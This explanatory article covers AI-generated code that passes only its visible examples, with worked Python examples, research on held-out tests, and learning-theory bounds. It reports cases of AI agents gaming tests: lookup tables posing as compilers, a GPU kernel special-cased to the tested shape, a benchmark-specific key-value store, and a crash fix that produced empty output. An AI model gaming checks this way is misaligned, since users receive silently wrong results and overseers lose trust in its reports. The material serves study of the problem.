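# Solving only the example inputs instead of the general problem

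## What does it mean for code to solve only the examples?

Large language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants such as Claude and Codex, write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. People often include a few example inputs with the outputs they should give. Sometimes the resulting program works on those examples and similar inputs but fails on others that the request plainly covered. Programmers call the crudest version of this hard-coding, and the broader fault overfitting to the examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, warns that Claude can concentrate on passing tests "at the expense of more general solutions" and provides a paragraph of instructions that users can paste in to discourage this.

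Suppose someone asks for a function that converts a duration in days, hours and minutes to a number of minutes. They add that "1h30m" should give 90 and "2h15m" should give 135.

The sentence about days, hours and minutes is the *specification*, the statement of what the program must do for every input it should accept. The *input domain* is the set of all inputs that the request covers, whether or not an example shows them. It includes "12h30m" and also "1d2h30m", though neither example in the request contains a day. It is unclear whether "1h 30m", with a space, belongs, but a sensible reader would include "3d" and exclude "soon".

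The two examples are *visible cases*. A visible case is an example or test that the model can see, along with its expected result, while it writes the code. Researchers also call these public tests, validation tests or development cases.

### Four programs that pass both examples

Here is one way to satisfy the examples, in the programming language Python:

```python
def lookup(text):
    answers = {"1h30m": 90, "2h15m": 135}
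    return answers.get(text, 0)
```

It stores the two answers and returns 0 for any other string whatsoever. The next program at least does some arithmetic:

```python
def positions(text):
    return int(text[0]) * 60 + int(text[2:4])
```

The program takes the first character as the hours and the third and fourth as the minutes, so it gets "5h45m" right even though no example shows it. On "12h30m", it takes "h3" as the minutes, which Python can't turn into a number, so the program stops with an error.

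A more flexible version searches for digits in front of an "h" and digits in front of an "m", wherever they stand:

```python
import re

def search(text):
    h = re.search(r"(\d+)h", text)
    m = re.search(r"(\d+)m", text)
    return (int(h[1]) if h else 0) * 60 + (int(m[1]) if m else 0)
```

Two-digit hours now work. But "1d2h30m" comes out as 150 instead of 1590, because the search skips over the day and its 1440 minutes.

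The last version accepts days, hours and minutes in that order, each of them optional, and refuses a string that contains anything else:

```python
def parse(text):
    parts = re.fullmatch(r"(?:(\d+)d)?(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?", text)
    if not text or parts is None:
        raise ValueError(f"cannot read duration: {text!r}")
    d, h, m = (int(p or 0) for p in parts.groups())
    return d * 1440 + h * 60 + m
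```

Anyone who checks only the two examples will see four programs that work. A few more inputs pull them apart:

| Input | Right answer | lookup | positions | search | parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1h30m (visible) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2h15m (visible) | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 12h30m | 750 | 0 | error | 750 | 750 |
| 45m | 45 | 0 | error | 45 | 45 |
| 1d2h30m | 1590 | 0 | error | 150 | 1590 |
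| 3d20h | 5520 | 0 | 200 | 1200 | 5520 |
| soon | refusal | 0 | error | 0 | error |

### Lookup tables, narrow rules and special cases

The `lookup` function is a *lookup table*, code that stores the visible inputs with their answers and computes nothing. This one has only two entries, but lookup tables can be much larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI coding agents, reports a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup table.

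`positions` and `search` are *narrow rules*. A narrow rule is a real computation that is correct on the visible cases but on only part of the input domain. The size of that part varies widely. `positions` handles the six hundred strings from "0h00m" to "9h59m" and little else, while `search` handles every duration without days. Both contain plausible arithmetic, so a reviewer skimming them is less likely to notice the problem than if they were tables of stored answers.

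A *special case* is a branch that fires only on one particular value from a visible case. None of the four programs has one, but it's easy to see how one gets in. Suppose the user notices the trouble with days and adds a third example, "1d2h30m" gives 1590. One extra line at the top of `search` satisfies it:

```python
    if text == "1d2h30m": return 1590
```

All three examples pass, but the code returns 180 for "1d3h" instead of 1620. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, describes this pattern as chains of "if" statements that check for the exact test inputs. It suggests changing the suspicious input slightly to check for this. Here, changing "1d2h30m" to "1d2h31m" should raise the answer by one minute, but the answer drops from 1590 to 151.

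Even without a test suite, a developer can end up with code that handles only a special case, because the code relies on an incidental detail of an example. Suppose a developer wants a check that flags every untrusted variable, meaning one whose contents come from outside the program and so might be controlled by an attacker. The developer gives the variable `user_comment` as an example. Code that looks for the name `user_comment` would flag it correctly, but would probably miss the next untrusted variable, which is likely to have a different name. The danger comes from the source of the contents, so the check has to look at that source.

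Some instances are harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses the term "visible-test overfitting" for code specialised to sample inputs, file names or expected strings from the tests. In one of its cases, an agent working on Carbon, a PHP library for dates and times, added a branch that checks whether someone has replaced the library's default conversion factors, because a visible test used that configuration. The branch contains no literal value from a test, and custom factors are a real feature that users might set, so the paper says only that the patch "may" overfit. It helps to ask whether the specification gives a reason for such a branch, or only the test does.

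### Held-out cases and the generalisation gap

The two ways to find narrowing are to read the code and to run it on *held-out cases*, which are inputs that the specification covers but the model never saw. The four rows in the middle of the table, from "12h30m" to "3d20h", can serve as held-out cases for the duration function.

Zhao and colleagues built 30 programming tasks on this plan, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature by itself. For a database, one visible test selects rows, another joins two tables and another groups results. The hidden tests combine those features in a single query. To keep the comparison fair, the hidden tests add no requirement that the agent wasn't given, and every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets,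 so a full score is possible. If the hidden tests added requirements, they could measure how well the agent guesses unstated wishes. For example, a hidden test for the duration function would be unfair if it included weeks.

A test case is held-out only as long as the model has not seen it. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes how to build AI agents from tests of their behaviour, keeping 30 to 60 per cent of the tests hidden during construction. The hidden tests include reworded requests and boundary values, such as an order whose price is exactly at the limit for a refund. Once an agent is in production, the procedure moves any hidden test it fails into the visible set and rebuilds the agent. Passing that test is then weaker evidence that the agent can handle inputs it has not seen.

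The *generalisation gap* is the score on visible cases minus the score on held-out cases. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, for a finished program *c*,

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where the first term is the share of visible tests that *c* passes and the second is the share of hidden ones. All four duration programs score 100 per cent on the visible cases. On the four held-out cases `lookup` and `positions` score nothing, `search` scores 50 per cent and `parse` scores 100. The gaps are therefore 100, 100, 50 and 0 percentage points.

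The size of the gap depends on which cases somebody chose to hold out. If the hidden set contained only "12h30m" and "45m", the gap for `search` would be zero and its problem with days would go undetected. The gap also doesn't show why the code fails. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap" and read a positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests, but the 50-point gap for `search` could easily come from an honest oversight, so judging intent requires other evidence.

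`lookup` and `positions` also have the same gap, but they aren't equally bad for someone using them. On the four held-out inputs, `lookup` returned four wrong numbers, and `positions` returned one wrong number and three errors.

### Loud and silent failure

A *silent failure* is a wrong result that arrives without an error or warning. A loud failure stops the program or reports a problem. The same program can fail both ways. `positions` crashes on "12h30m", but given "3d20h" it reads the days as hours and the hours as minutes, and returns 200.

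Suppose a consultancy uses the duration function to bill its clients. If the function crashes on "12h30m", somebody sees the error that day, before any invoice goes out. If it turns "1d2h30m" into 150, a client pays for two and a half hours of work instead of twenty-six and a half, and the error is easy to miss because 150 is a believable number of minutes. In this respect `search` is more dangerous than `lookup`, even though it is the better program. `lookup` returns 0 for nearly every input, and someone will probably question a column of zeros, whereas `search` is usually right and its wrong answers look plausible.

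Research on silent faults in ordinary software supports this. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 closed problem reports for Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible faults that caused wrong behaviour with no crash, hang or error message. In one of them, a user trained a small model to 100 per cent accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and got 50 per cent. Tambon and colleagues point out that users who notice something odd may blame their own code first, since nothing points to the toolkit. These faults were human mistakes rather than code that an AI system wrote to match examples, but both are hard to trace, and the person with the wrong invoice would probably check the invoice template first.

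Tools also help much less with silent failures. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists ways to detect loud faults: an exception leaves a message, a timeout catches a program that hangs, and standard checkers detect memory errors. A wrong number triggers none of these, so somebody has to know the right number to recognise the error.

Researchers face the same obstacle. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven language models, in what it describes as the largest analysis of its kind. It included only programs that failed to compile or crashed, since those come with a diagnostic message. It excluded silent failures, where a program runs but gives wrong answers, because judging those requires reasoning about what the program was for. It did find that the generated code often lacked basic input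 checks, like the one that makes `parse` refuse "soon" where `search` returns 0. The models studied include GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind the best of 2026, so the frequency may have changed since.

A repair can replace an obvious failure with one that is harder to notice. Vendetect, a tool made by the security firm Trail of Bits, finds code that one repository has copied from another. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), written by the tool's developer, describes a case in which Vendetect crashed and the user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The tool no longer crashed, but its output was empty. The real cause was the user's input, a repository with two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the file system on the user's Mac could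 not keep apart. In effect, Claude had one example to satisfy, that this command should not crash, and a program that prints nothing satisfies it. The developer caught the fault in review with the help of the tool's unit tests, which failed on the new version. A user without such tests might have taken the empty output to mean that no code had been copied.

### When narrow code is correct

Whether narrow code is wrong depends on the input domain, which is sometimes small. If a booking form offers two meeting lengths, "1h30m" and "2h15m", and the user wants a function for that form, a table with two entries is a complete solution and arguably the best one, since anyone can check it at a glance. It should still reject a third value rather than return 0. If another part of the program produces the durations and never writes days, `search` handles every input it will receive.

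Anthropic's guide includes sample text against hard-coding, which asks for code that works "for all valid inputs, not just the test cases". The guide also says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to over-engineer, and offers sample text telling the model not to design for hypothetical future needs or handle situations that can't arise. The two instructions are compatible as long as somebody knows which inputs are valid. Supporting days is not a hypothetical need, because the duration request includes them, but adding weeks or seconds would be over-building. The over-engineering advice still calls for checking data from users or other systems, which includes a duration that a person types into a box.

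Narrow code is also defensible when its limits are clear. A developer may want support for hours and minutes today and days next week. If the model writes in its reply that the function doesn't handle days, and the function raises an error when it meets one, the program is correct for the smaller set of inputs it accepts. A code comment does less, because the caller gets 150 whether or not anyone has read it. For `search`, adding the error takes one more line, which rejects any string that contains a "d". The user who asked for days still doesn't have them, but will find that out the first time someone enters one.

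## How does code end up limited to certain formats, sizes or values?

The `search` function left out days, which the request had mentioned, so anyone who compares the code with the request can spot the mistake. A mistake is harder to spot when the code relies on something nobody mentioned, for example that every sample file uses commas or that every sample number is positive.

Suppose a company wants a function that adds up its sales. Every branch, from Leeds to Munich, sends a CSV file each month, which is a table saved as plain text. The first line names the columns, and the function should return the total of the `amount` column. The request includes the Leeds file as an example, with the right total, 2,230.50:

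```
date,branch,amount
2026-03-02,Leeds,"1,250.00"
2026-03-03,Leeds,980.50
```

A model might answer with this:

```python
import csv

def total(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        rows = list(csv.reader(f))[1:]
    return sum(float(row[2].replace(",", "")) for row in rows)
```

The function returns 2230.5 for the Leeds file, as it should.

### How a coincidence becomes an assumption

Some properties of the Leeds file come from the request, such as the line of column names, while others are accidental, such as the amount being in the third column. The code can find the amount with `row[2]`, the third item in a row (Python counts from zero), or by looking up the column name `amount`. Both versions give 2230.5 on this file, so running the example gives no reason to prefer either. With `row[2]`, the assumption that amounts come third is easy to overlook because it isn't stated in the code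 or the output. It starts to matter when another branch sends a file with different columns.

The short function contains several assumptions like this. Here is what happens if Munich makes the same two sales but records them differently, on a computer that reads text as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text today:

| Assumption | Munich's file | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is in the third column | Invoice numbers 20417 and 20418 come before the amounts | 40835.0 | silent |
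| Commas separate the columns | Semicolons separate them | error | loud |
| Commas group the thousands | The amounts are "1.250,00" and "980,50" | 98051.25 | silent |
| The text is in UTF-8 | "München" is in an older encoding, Latin-1 | error | loud |

### File formats and column names

Whether reading the wrong column causes an error is partly luck. Invoice numbers can be added up, so the function returns a wrong total without raising an error. If the third column held customers' names, the function would stop at the first one. Looking the column up by name would work for both files.

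Code can also end up limited to one file location. If the example file is at `/home/ana/sales/march.csv` and the model writes that path into the program, the program will probably stop on a colleague's computer because the file doesn't exist there. It will run on Ana's computer, but in April it could still read the March file and report the old total as the new one. An agent that repairs software can make the same mistake by writing the path of a folder in its test environment into the patch.

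*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in a task to convert the files in a folder to CSV. All six models tested wrote code that processed the top-level files but ignored the subfolders. A user with files in subfolders would get an incomplete set of converted files, though a user whose files were all at the top level would never notice the problem.

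### Text encoding and locale

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding determines which numbers stand for which letters. UTF-8, Latin-1 and Windows-1252 use the same numbers for the letters of plain English, so the Leeds file works with any of them, but UTF-8 stores the "ü" in "München" differently from the other two. A program that reads a Latin-1 file as UTF-8 will stop at the "ü", because the Latin-1 sequence isn't valid UTF-8. A program that reads a UTF-8 file as Windows-1252 turns "München" into "MÃ¼nchen" without reporting an error. The total is still right, but a report of sales by branch might list Munich twice, once under each spelling.

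A locale is a set of regional conventions for things like numbers and dates. In Germany, a comma usually marks the decimals and a full stop groups the thousands, the opposite of British practice. The function deletes every comma, so it reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 and "980,50" as 98050, which makes the total about 44 times too high. Ordinary sales like these raise no error. A rare large sale such as "1.250.000,00" would stop the program, because two full stops remain after the comma is deleted and Python can't read the result as a number.

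Code can also be limited to one date format. Code written for month-first dates will reject "25/04/2026", but it will read "03/04/2026" as 4 March when a British branch means 3 April.

### Input size and memory

The function also loads the whole file into memory before it adds anything up. This makes no difference with two sales. With a file larger than the computer's memory, the program will slow down and probably crash, though this failure is at least easy to notice. Adding each amount as the program reads it would avoid the problem.

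Larger inputs can also make a program too slow to be useful, even if its answers are right. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, looked for this in 30 programs that AI systems had rewritten to score better on fixed sets of workloads. One program assigns AI models to graphics processors. The human-written version checks each processor once for each model it places. One rewritten version compares every processor with all the others for each model, so doubling the number of processors roughly quadruples the work instead of doubling it. The rewrite scored better on the benchmark workloads, but on a large cluster, demand could change before it finishes calculating.

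Zhou and colleagues found 49 weaknesses in the 30 programs by comparing them with the human-written originals on new workloads. Of these, 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results and 6 the quality of the solution. Their tool searches for workloads on which the new program performs poorly, so these numbers don't measure how often a typical user would encounter problems.

GPU kernels are small programs that carry out one calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. A programmer who knows the tables' dimensions, called their shape, can often make a kernel faster by writing it for that shape alone. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider this a legitimate optimisation. It becomes a fault if the request covers other shapes. The usual checks may not detect the fault, because each task in KernelBench, a widely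 used set of kernel-writing problems, has only one input configuration, as Lange, Sun and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025).

A typical fault comes from the way kernels divide data into blocks. If a block holds four numbers but a row has only three, the kernel has to ignore the empty fourth place. Softmax, a common calculation in neural networks, turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to one, so a row of three zeros should give a third for each. If the kernel treats the empty place as another zero, each gets a quarter. Rows of four or eight numbers come out right because they leave no empty places.

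*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tested two softmax kernels with planted faults of this type. Both passed a check at a fixed shape, but on 30 generated cases with varying shapes, one failed 10 and the other failed 13. The results show how much a fixed-shape check can miss, but not how often models make these faults, since the researchers planted them.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) offers some evidence from kernels written by models. It checked them one shape at a time and classified 683 failures. In 365 of these, the kernel didn't compile for that shape. In 257 of the other 318, the kernel ran without an error but returned a table of the right size with the wrong numbers in it. Kernels from GPT-5.5 compiled for every shape, but those from GLM-5.1 compiled for only 60.9 per cent.

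Mentioning a size in the request doesn't necessarily make the code narrow. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models for three kinds of kernel at ten sizes each, and about the same share of kernels worked at each size. The models also reused a few familiar settings for dividing up the work, whatever the size. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78 per cent of the kernels. This may make the kernels slower, but it suggests the models adapted too little to the stated size rather than too much. The prompts named the sizes in advance, so this is weaker evidence about sizes a model hasn't seen.

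### Regularities in the data

Test data often has patterns that real data lacks. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps other numbers unchanged. KernelBench tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

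For any other shape the kernel does the real calculation, so testing it at different sizes would find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when an input of exactly the tested shape contains a negative number, and the kernel then returns a wrong result without raising an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the shapes fixed and changed the values, multiplying them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. These extra tests affected 14 per cent of the 250 problems, though not all of these are necessarily shortcuts like the one for ReLU, because the tests also catch ordinary numerical errors.

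Ion Stoica and his colleagues at UC Berkeley encountered a more elaborate case when they used AI agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* that after about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became roughly six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers requests.

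The benchmark generated each value from its key and a short seed, using a fixed formula. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that stored a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each request, so the correctness checks passed. In the paper's sample specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, and the memory budget is 8 GB. The seeds would take up only 4 GB, so they could all stay in fast memory.

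A customer's address can't be recomputed from a seed, so this store would be useless for real data. It would probably also fail silently, returning generated bytes instead of the address.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same group, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) see two separate problems and argue that fixing either one would leave the other in place. The requirements did not include keeping whatever values users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable. The claim about the requirements is debatable, because the sample specification in the earlier paper requires a read to return the last value written, which seems to cover a customer's address. If the agent had similar instructions, the specification was good enough and only the test data was too narrow.

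Liu and colleagues also describe a key-value store that relied on a pattern in the keys. The test data was recorded from real traffic at Meta, and its keys were whole numbers with few gaps. Key-value stores normally have a hash function to spread keys over the available slots and some way to handle two keys that land in the same slot. The agent's program had neither and used the last binary digits of the key as the slot number. With eight slots, keys 0 to 7 each get their own, but key 11 shares slot 3 with key 3. According to Liu and colleagues, the store would then silently return wrong results. They add that if a user's keys really are all closely packed whole numbers, this should be in the specification, and the same design becomes a reasonable optimisation.

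### When the example is a crash

Security repairs are a good place to look for narrow code because there is often a single known input that crashes the program. As with Vendetect, a repair can stop the crash without removing the underlying fault.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, studied this at Northwestern University using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patched program still crashed on the known input and whether it passed the project's existing tests. They then ran held-out tests, which the agent never saw and which the maintainers had added with their own fix.

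In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` produces a list of values between two limits. A bug made it crash on the call `range(9.9, [])`, where one limit is an empty list. One possible patch raises an error whenever either limit isn't text, just before the code that would crash. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The maintainers' test catches the mistake because it includes that call.

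Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models in the study, wrote patches that stopped the crash for 90.2 per cent of the bugs and passed the maintainers' tests for 60.7 per cent. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. The figures for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, were 77.7 and 43.8 per cent, so newer models are doing better on both measures.

In that comparison the agent received a description of the bug but not the crashing input itself, so the gap isn't a direct measure of fitting code to a visible case. Le and colleagues tested the effect of showing the input in a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.0:

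| Bugs | Crashing input shown? | Crash stopped | Maintainers' tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 in Go | no | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| 62 in Go | yes | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| 25 in C and C++ | no | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| 25 in C and C++ | yes | 92.0% | 36.0% |

For the Go projects, seeing the input let the agent stop 16 more crashes but pass the maintainers' tests on only 4 more bugs, so it mostly helped the agent handle the example input itself. The difference of four bugs could be chance, since each figure comes from a single run. Seeing the input made no difference for the C and C++ projects, where it was usually a file of raw data that reveals little about the cause, and where the bug description already included a trace of the crash.

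Some of the patches that failed the maintainers' tests may still be good repairs. Le and colleagues note that such tests, unlike the hidden ones in SpecBench, can also check whether a patch follows the project's conventions and intended design, which a bug report may not explain. Still, checking only that the crash is gone is clearly not enough. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark with one crashing input per task, but warns that a passing patch may only suppress the crash and that the model may have memorised the published fixes.

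### When the request leaves the detail open

Sometimes code fails because the request left out a detail, rather than because of the examples. Sharifloo and colleagues examined 114 benchmark tasks that all six of their models failed. Of these, 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 difficult tasks. In some of them, the models had to write a CSV file and chose sensible column names, but the tests required different names that the request had not given. In the sales function, by contrast, the request named the `amount` column and the code ignored it.

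Better models can do worse on such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than Llama 3.3 70B on the other three benchmarks in the study, but it failed 109 of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, while Llama failed 101. In one task, the program had to go through a range of network addresses. Claude's code skipped two addresses that networks conventionally reserve, and it failed the tests. Llama's code passed because it included every address, as the request literally said.

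The problem also affects repairs to real software. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It found that the tests occasionally rejected correct patches because of hidden constraints, and stating those constraints in the prompt could reduce such failures.

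Liu and colleagues had a similar experience when they asked an agent for a key-value store with an 8 GB memory budget. The agent's first working version used all 8 GB before handling any requests and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The researchers had assumed any sensible design would leave some memory for handling requests, but they hadn't written that down. Once they added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15 per cent free.

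## Why do a few examples not settle which program is wanted?

The researchers could fix the memory problem by writing down what they wanted. Adding more examples is less reliable, because as long as the examples leave out some possible inputs, several programs will fit the examples but give different outputs elsewhere.

Suppose a user wants a function of a whole number x and shows that 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. Squaring the number fits, but so does this formula:

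$$x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

The formula x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives the same answers as x² at 1, 2 and 3, because one of the brackets is zero at each of those inputs. At 4 the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, so the formula gives 22 where squaring gives 16. Multiplying the added term by a constant c makes the answer at 4 equal to 16 + 6c, which can be any number. If the user adds the example that 4 gives 16, including a further bracket, (x − 4), makes the formulas agree at 4 too, and they first differ at 5.

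Almost anyone would choose squaring here, and would very probably be right. But that choice depends on the reader's own preference for simple rules as well as on the examples.

### Counting the functions that fit

The possibilities are easier to count when there are only a few inputs. A company might pay or refuse expense claims based on three facts: whether there is a receipt, whether a manager approved the claim, and whether it is under the spending limit. That makes eight kinds of claim. A function has to return "pay" or "refuse" for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

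Each new example fixes one answer and halves the number of functions that still fit. Four examples leave 16. For any kind of claim not in the examples, eight of those functions return "pay" and eight return "refuse", so fitting the examples doesn't determine the right answer for the other claims.

Suppose the company pays a claim that meets all three conditions and refuses one that meets none. It also pays a claim with a receipt and approval that is over the limit, and refuses one whose only merit is being under the limit. At least five simple rules fit all four decisions. They are to require a receipt, to require approval, to require both, to require either one, or to require any two of the three conditions. This is how they treat the other four kinds of claim:

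| Claim | Receipt | Approval | Both | Either | Any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | refuse | pay | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Approval, under the limit | refuse | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| Receipt only | pay | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Receipt, under the limit | pay | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

A lookup table also fits the examples. If it stores the four decisions and refuses every other claim, it behaves exactly like the rule that requires both. With "pay" as its default answer instead, it behaves like the rule that requires either. So a lookup table can be right about every claim, but only if its default happens to suit the rule the company had in mind.

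### Why short programs are a better bet

A short program that fits the examples is more likely to be the one wanted than a long program that fits them. A wrong program fits only by coincidence, and this is less likely to happen among short programs because there are fewer of them.

A program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a 90 per cent chance of passing one randomly chosen example, but only about one chance in 38,000 of passing 100 of them. If a learner chooses from 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one program this bad will pass all 100 is therefore below 3 per cent.

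Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, proves the general version. A learner that always picks a program that fits all its examples has enough of them when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of programs the learner can choose from, and |H| is the number of programs in H. ε is the largest share of future inputs on which the user will tolerate a wrong answer, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky set of examples fails to rule out a program that is wrong more often than that. H must contain at least one program that is always right.

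With 1,000 programs, an error rate of 10 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, the logarithms are about 6.9 and 3.0. Their sum divided by 0.1 is about 99, so 100 examples are enough. With only two examples, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 495 per cent on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Real programming languages allow far more than 1,000 programs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound in which the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to program length. The `parse` function for durations is about 250 characters long. If each character could be any of 64, a learner choosing among all strings of that length would need more than 10,000 examples for the same guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, so a learner may do well with far fewer, but it gives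 no such guarantee for a program chosen from two examples.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average error over all inputs. If one duration in a hundred contains a day, a function that gets all of those wrong and the rest right has an error rate of 1 per cent.

### Why the bound doesn't support a lookup table

A lookup table fits its examples perfectly. Kanade writes one as a chain of "if" statements, one for each example, and objects that, as an explanation, it is as long as the data.

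A learner that stores answers must be able to store any answers it receives. For m different inputs with yes-or-no answers, there are 2ᵐ possible tables, so ln|H| is at least m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the bound then requires more than 6.9m examples, but the learner has only m. Adding examples doesn't help, because the number of possible tables grows with them.

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* shows that a program that fits the examples has predictive power if its length grows more slowly than the number of examples. As the two growth rates get closer, the number of examples needed for the guarantee rises towards infinity. A long program may still be correct, but passing the examples is poor evidence that it is.

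A learner can also miss a short rule that fits the examples. Singhal and colleagues trained a small neural network, BLOOM-75M, on 100,000 strings of zeros and ones. The correct label for each string depended on whether ten particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. A short program can compute that rule, and a learner that searched through such programs would have been guaranteed about 99.5 per cent accuracy. With strings of 100 digits, the network labelled all its training examples correctly but only 50.7 per cent of new ones, about the same as random guessing.

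### Examples that a user picks

The bound also assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the later inputs, which is rarely true of the examples in a prompt. A user who attaches the Leeds sales file could add a thousand more rows from Leeds, and they would be good evidence about Leeds but would not contain the semicolons that Munich uses.

Hand-picked examples can also work much better than random ones. If one duration in a hundred contains a day, a user would need about 300 random durations for a 95 per cent chance of including one with a day. A user who knows that days matter can include one in the first example. How much an example helps identify the wanted program therefore depends on why the user chose it.

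### Programming by example

Long before language models could write code, researchers were building systems that infer a program from examples, an approach they call programming by example. The best-known case is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel. The user fills in a few cells of a new column, and the system works out the rest. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, explains how FlashFill chooses among the programs that fit the user's examples.

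Gulwani started by reading help forums, where users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract codes like 865-000-0000 from longer lines of text. A human expert first suggested a narrow rule, taking the 12 characters after the first square bracket, which worked until a line had no bracket. The expert's second rule, also narrow, took the characters around the first hyphen, and it failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". Only the third program, which looked for the pattern of the whole code, worked on the user's data.

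Even a tiny task has many solutions. To get "706" out of "425-706-7709", a program could take the second number, the second-to-last group of letters or digits, or everything between the first hyphen and the last. If the input has a country code in front, as in "1-425-706-7709", these three rules give 425, 706 and 425-706.

FlashFill partly addresses this by restricting its language. Its programs can copy parts of the input, insert fixed text, repeat a step and choose between cases, but they can't do arithmetic or look anything up. Gulwani restricted the language mainly to make the search fast. By the bound above, fewer examples are also needed when the set of possible programs is smaller.

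The system then tries to cover the examples with as few separate cases as possible. Gulwani notes that a program with a separate case for every example would trivially satisfy them all without generalising.

Several programs usually fit the examples, so FlashFill ranks them. Programs rank higher if they have fewer parts, use broad classes of characters rather than narrow ones, or find positions by a pattern rather than by counting from the start or end of the text. A ranking like this would put the `search` function for durations above `positions`. Gulwani admits that some of these preferences are subjective, but they worked well on his collection of more than 100 tasks, none of which took more than four rounds of interaction with the user.

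FlashFill doesn't rely entirely on its ranking. It runs the remaining programs on every row of the spreadsheet and highlights any cell where their outputs differ, so that the user can check it. Differences on inputs outside the spreadsheet don't matter. Someone writing a function for next month's sales files lacks this advantage, because they can't run the candidates on data that doesn't exist yet.

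One of Gulwani's own success stories shows how a restricted language can exclude the intended rule and leave one that fits the examples by coincidence. A colleague had a weekly list of web addresses with the number of visits to each, and wanted to count only visits to pages in a "pictures" folder. FlashFill's language had no way to refer to the word "pictures", but FlashFill found a program that relied on the number of slashes in each address. Every picture page on the list had exactly six, and no other page did, so the total was correct. But a page at `/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2011/talk.html` also has six slashes, so the program would count its visits if it appeared the following week.

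Rankings can also favour the wrong program. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, discuss a system that learns from one example, in which "Richard Feynman" becomes "Mr Feynman". The simplest program that fits prints "Mr Feynman" for everybody. Penalising fixed text avoids this, but one system that did so took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

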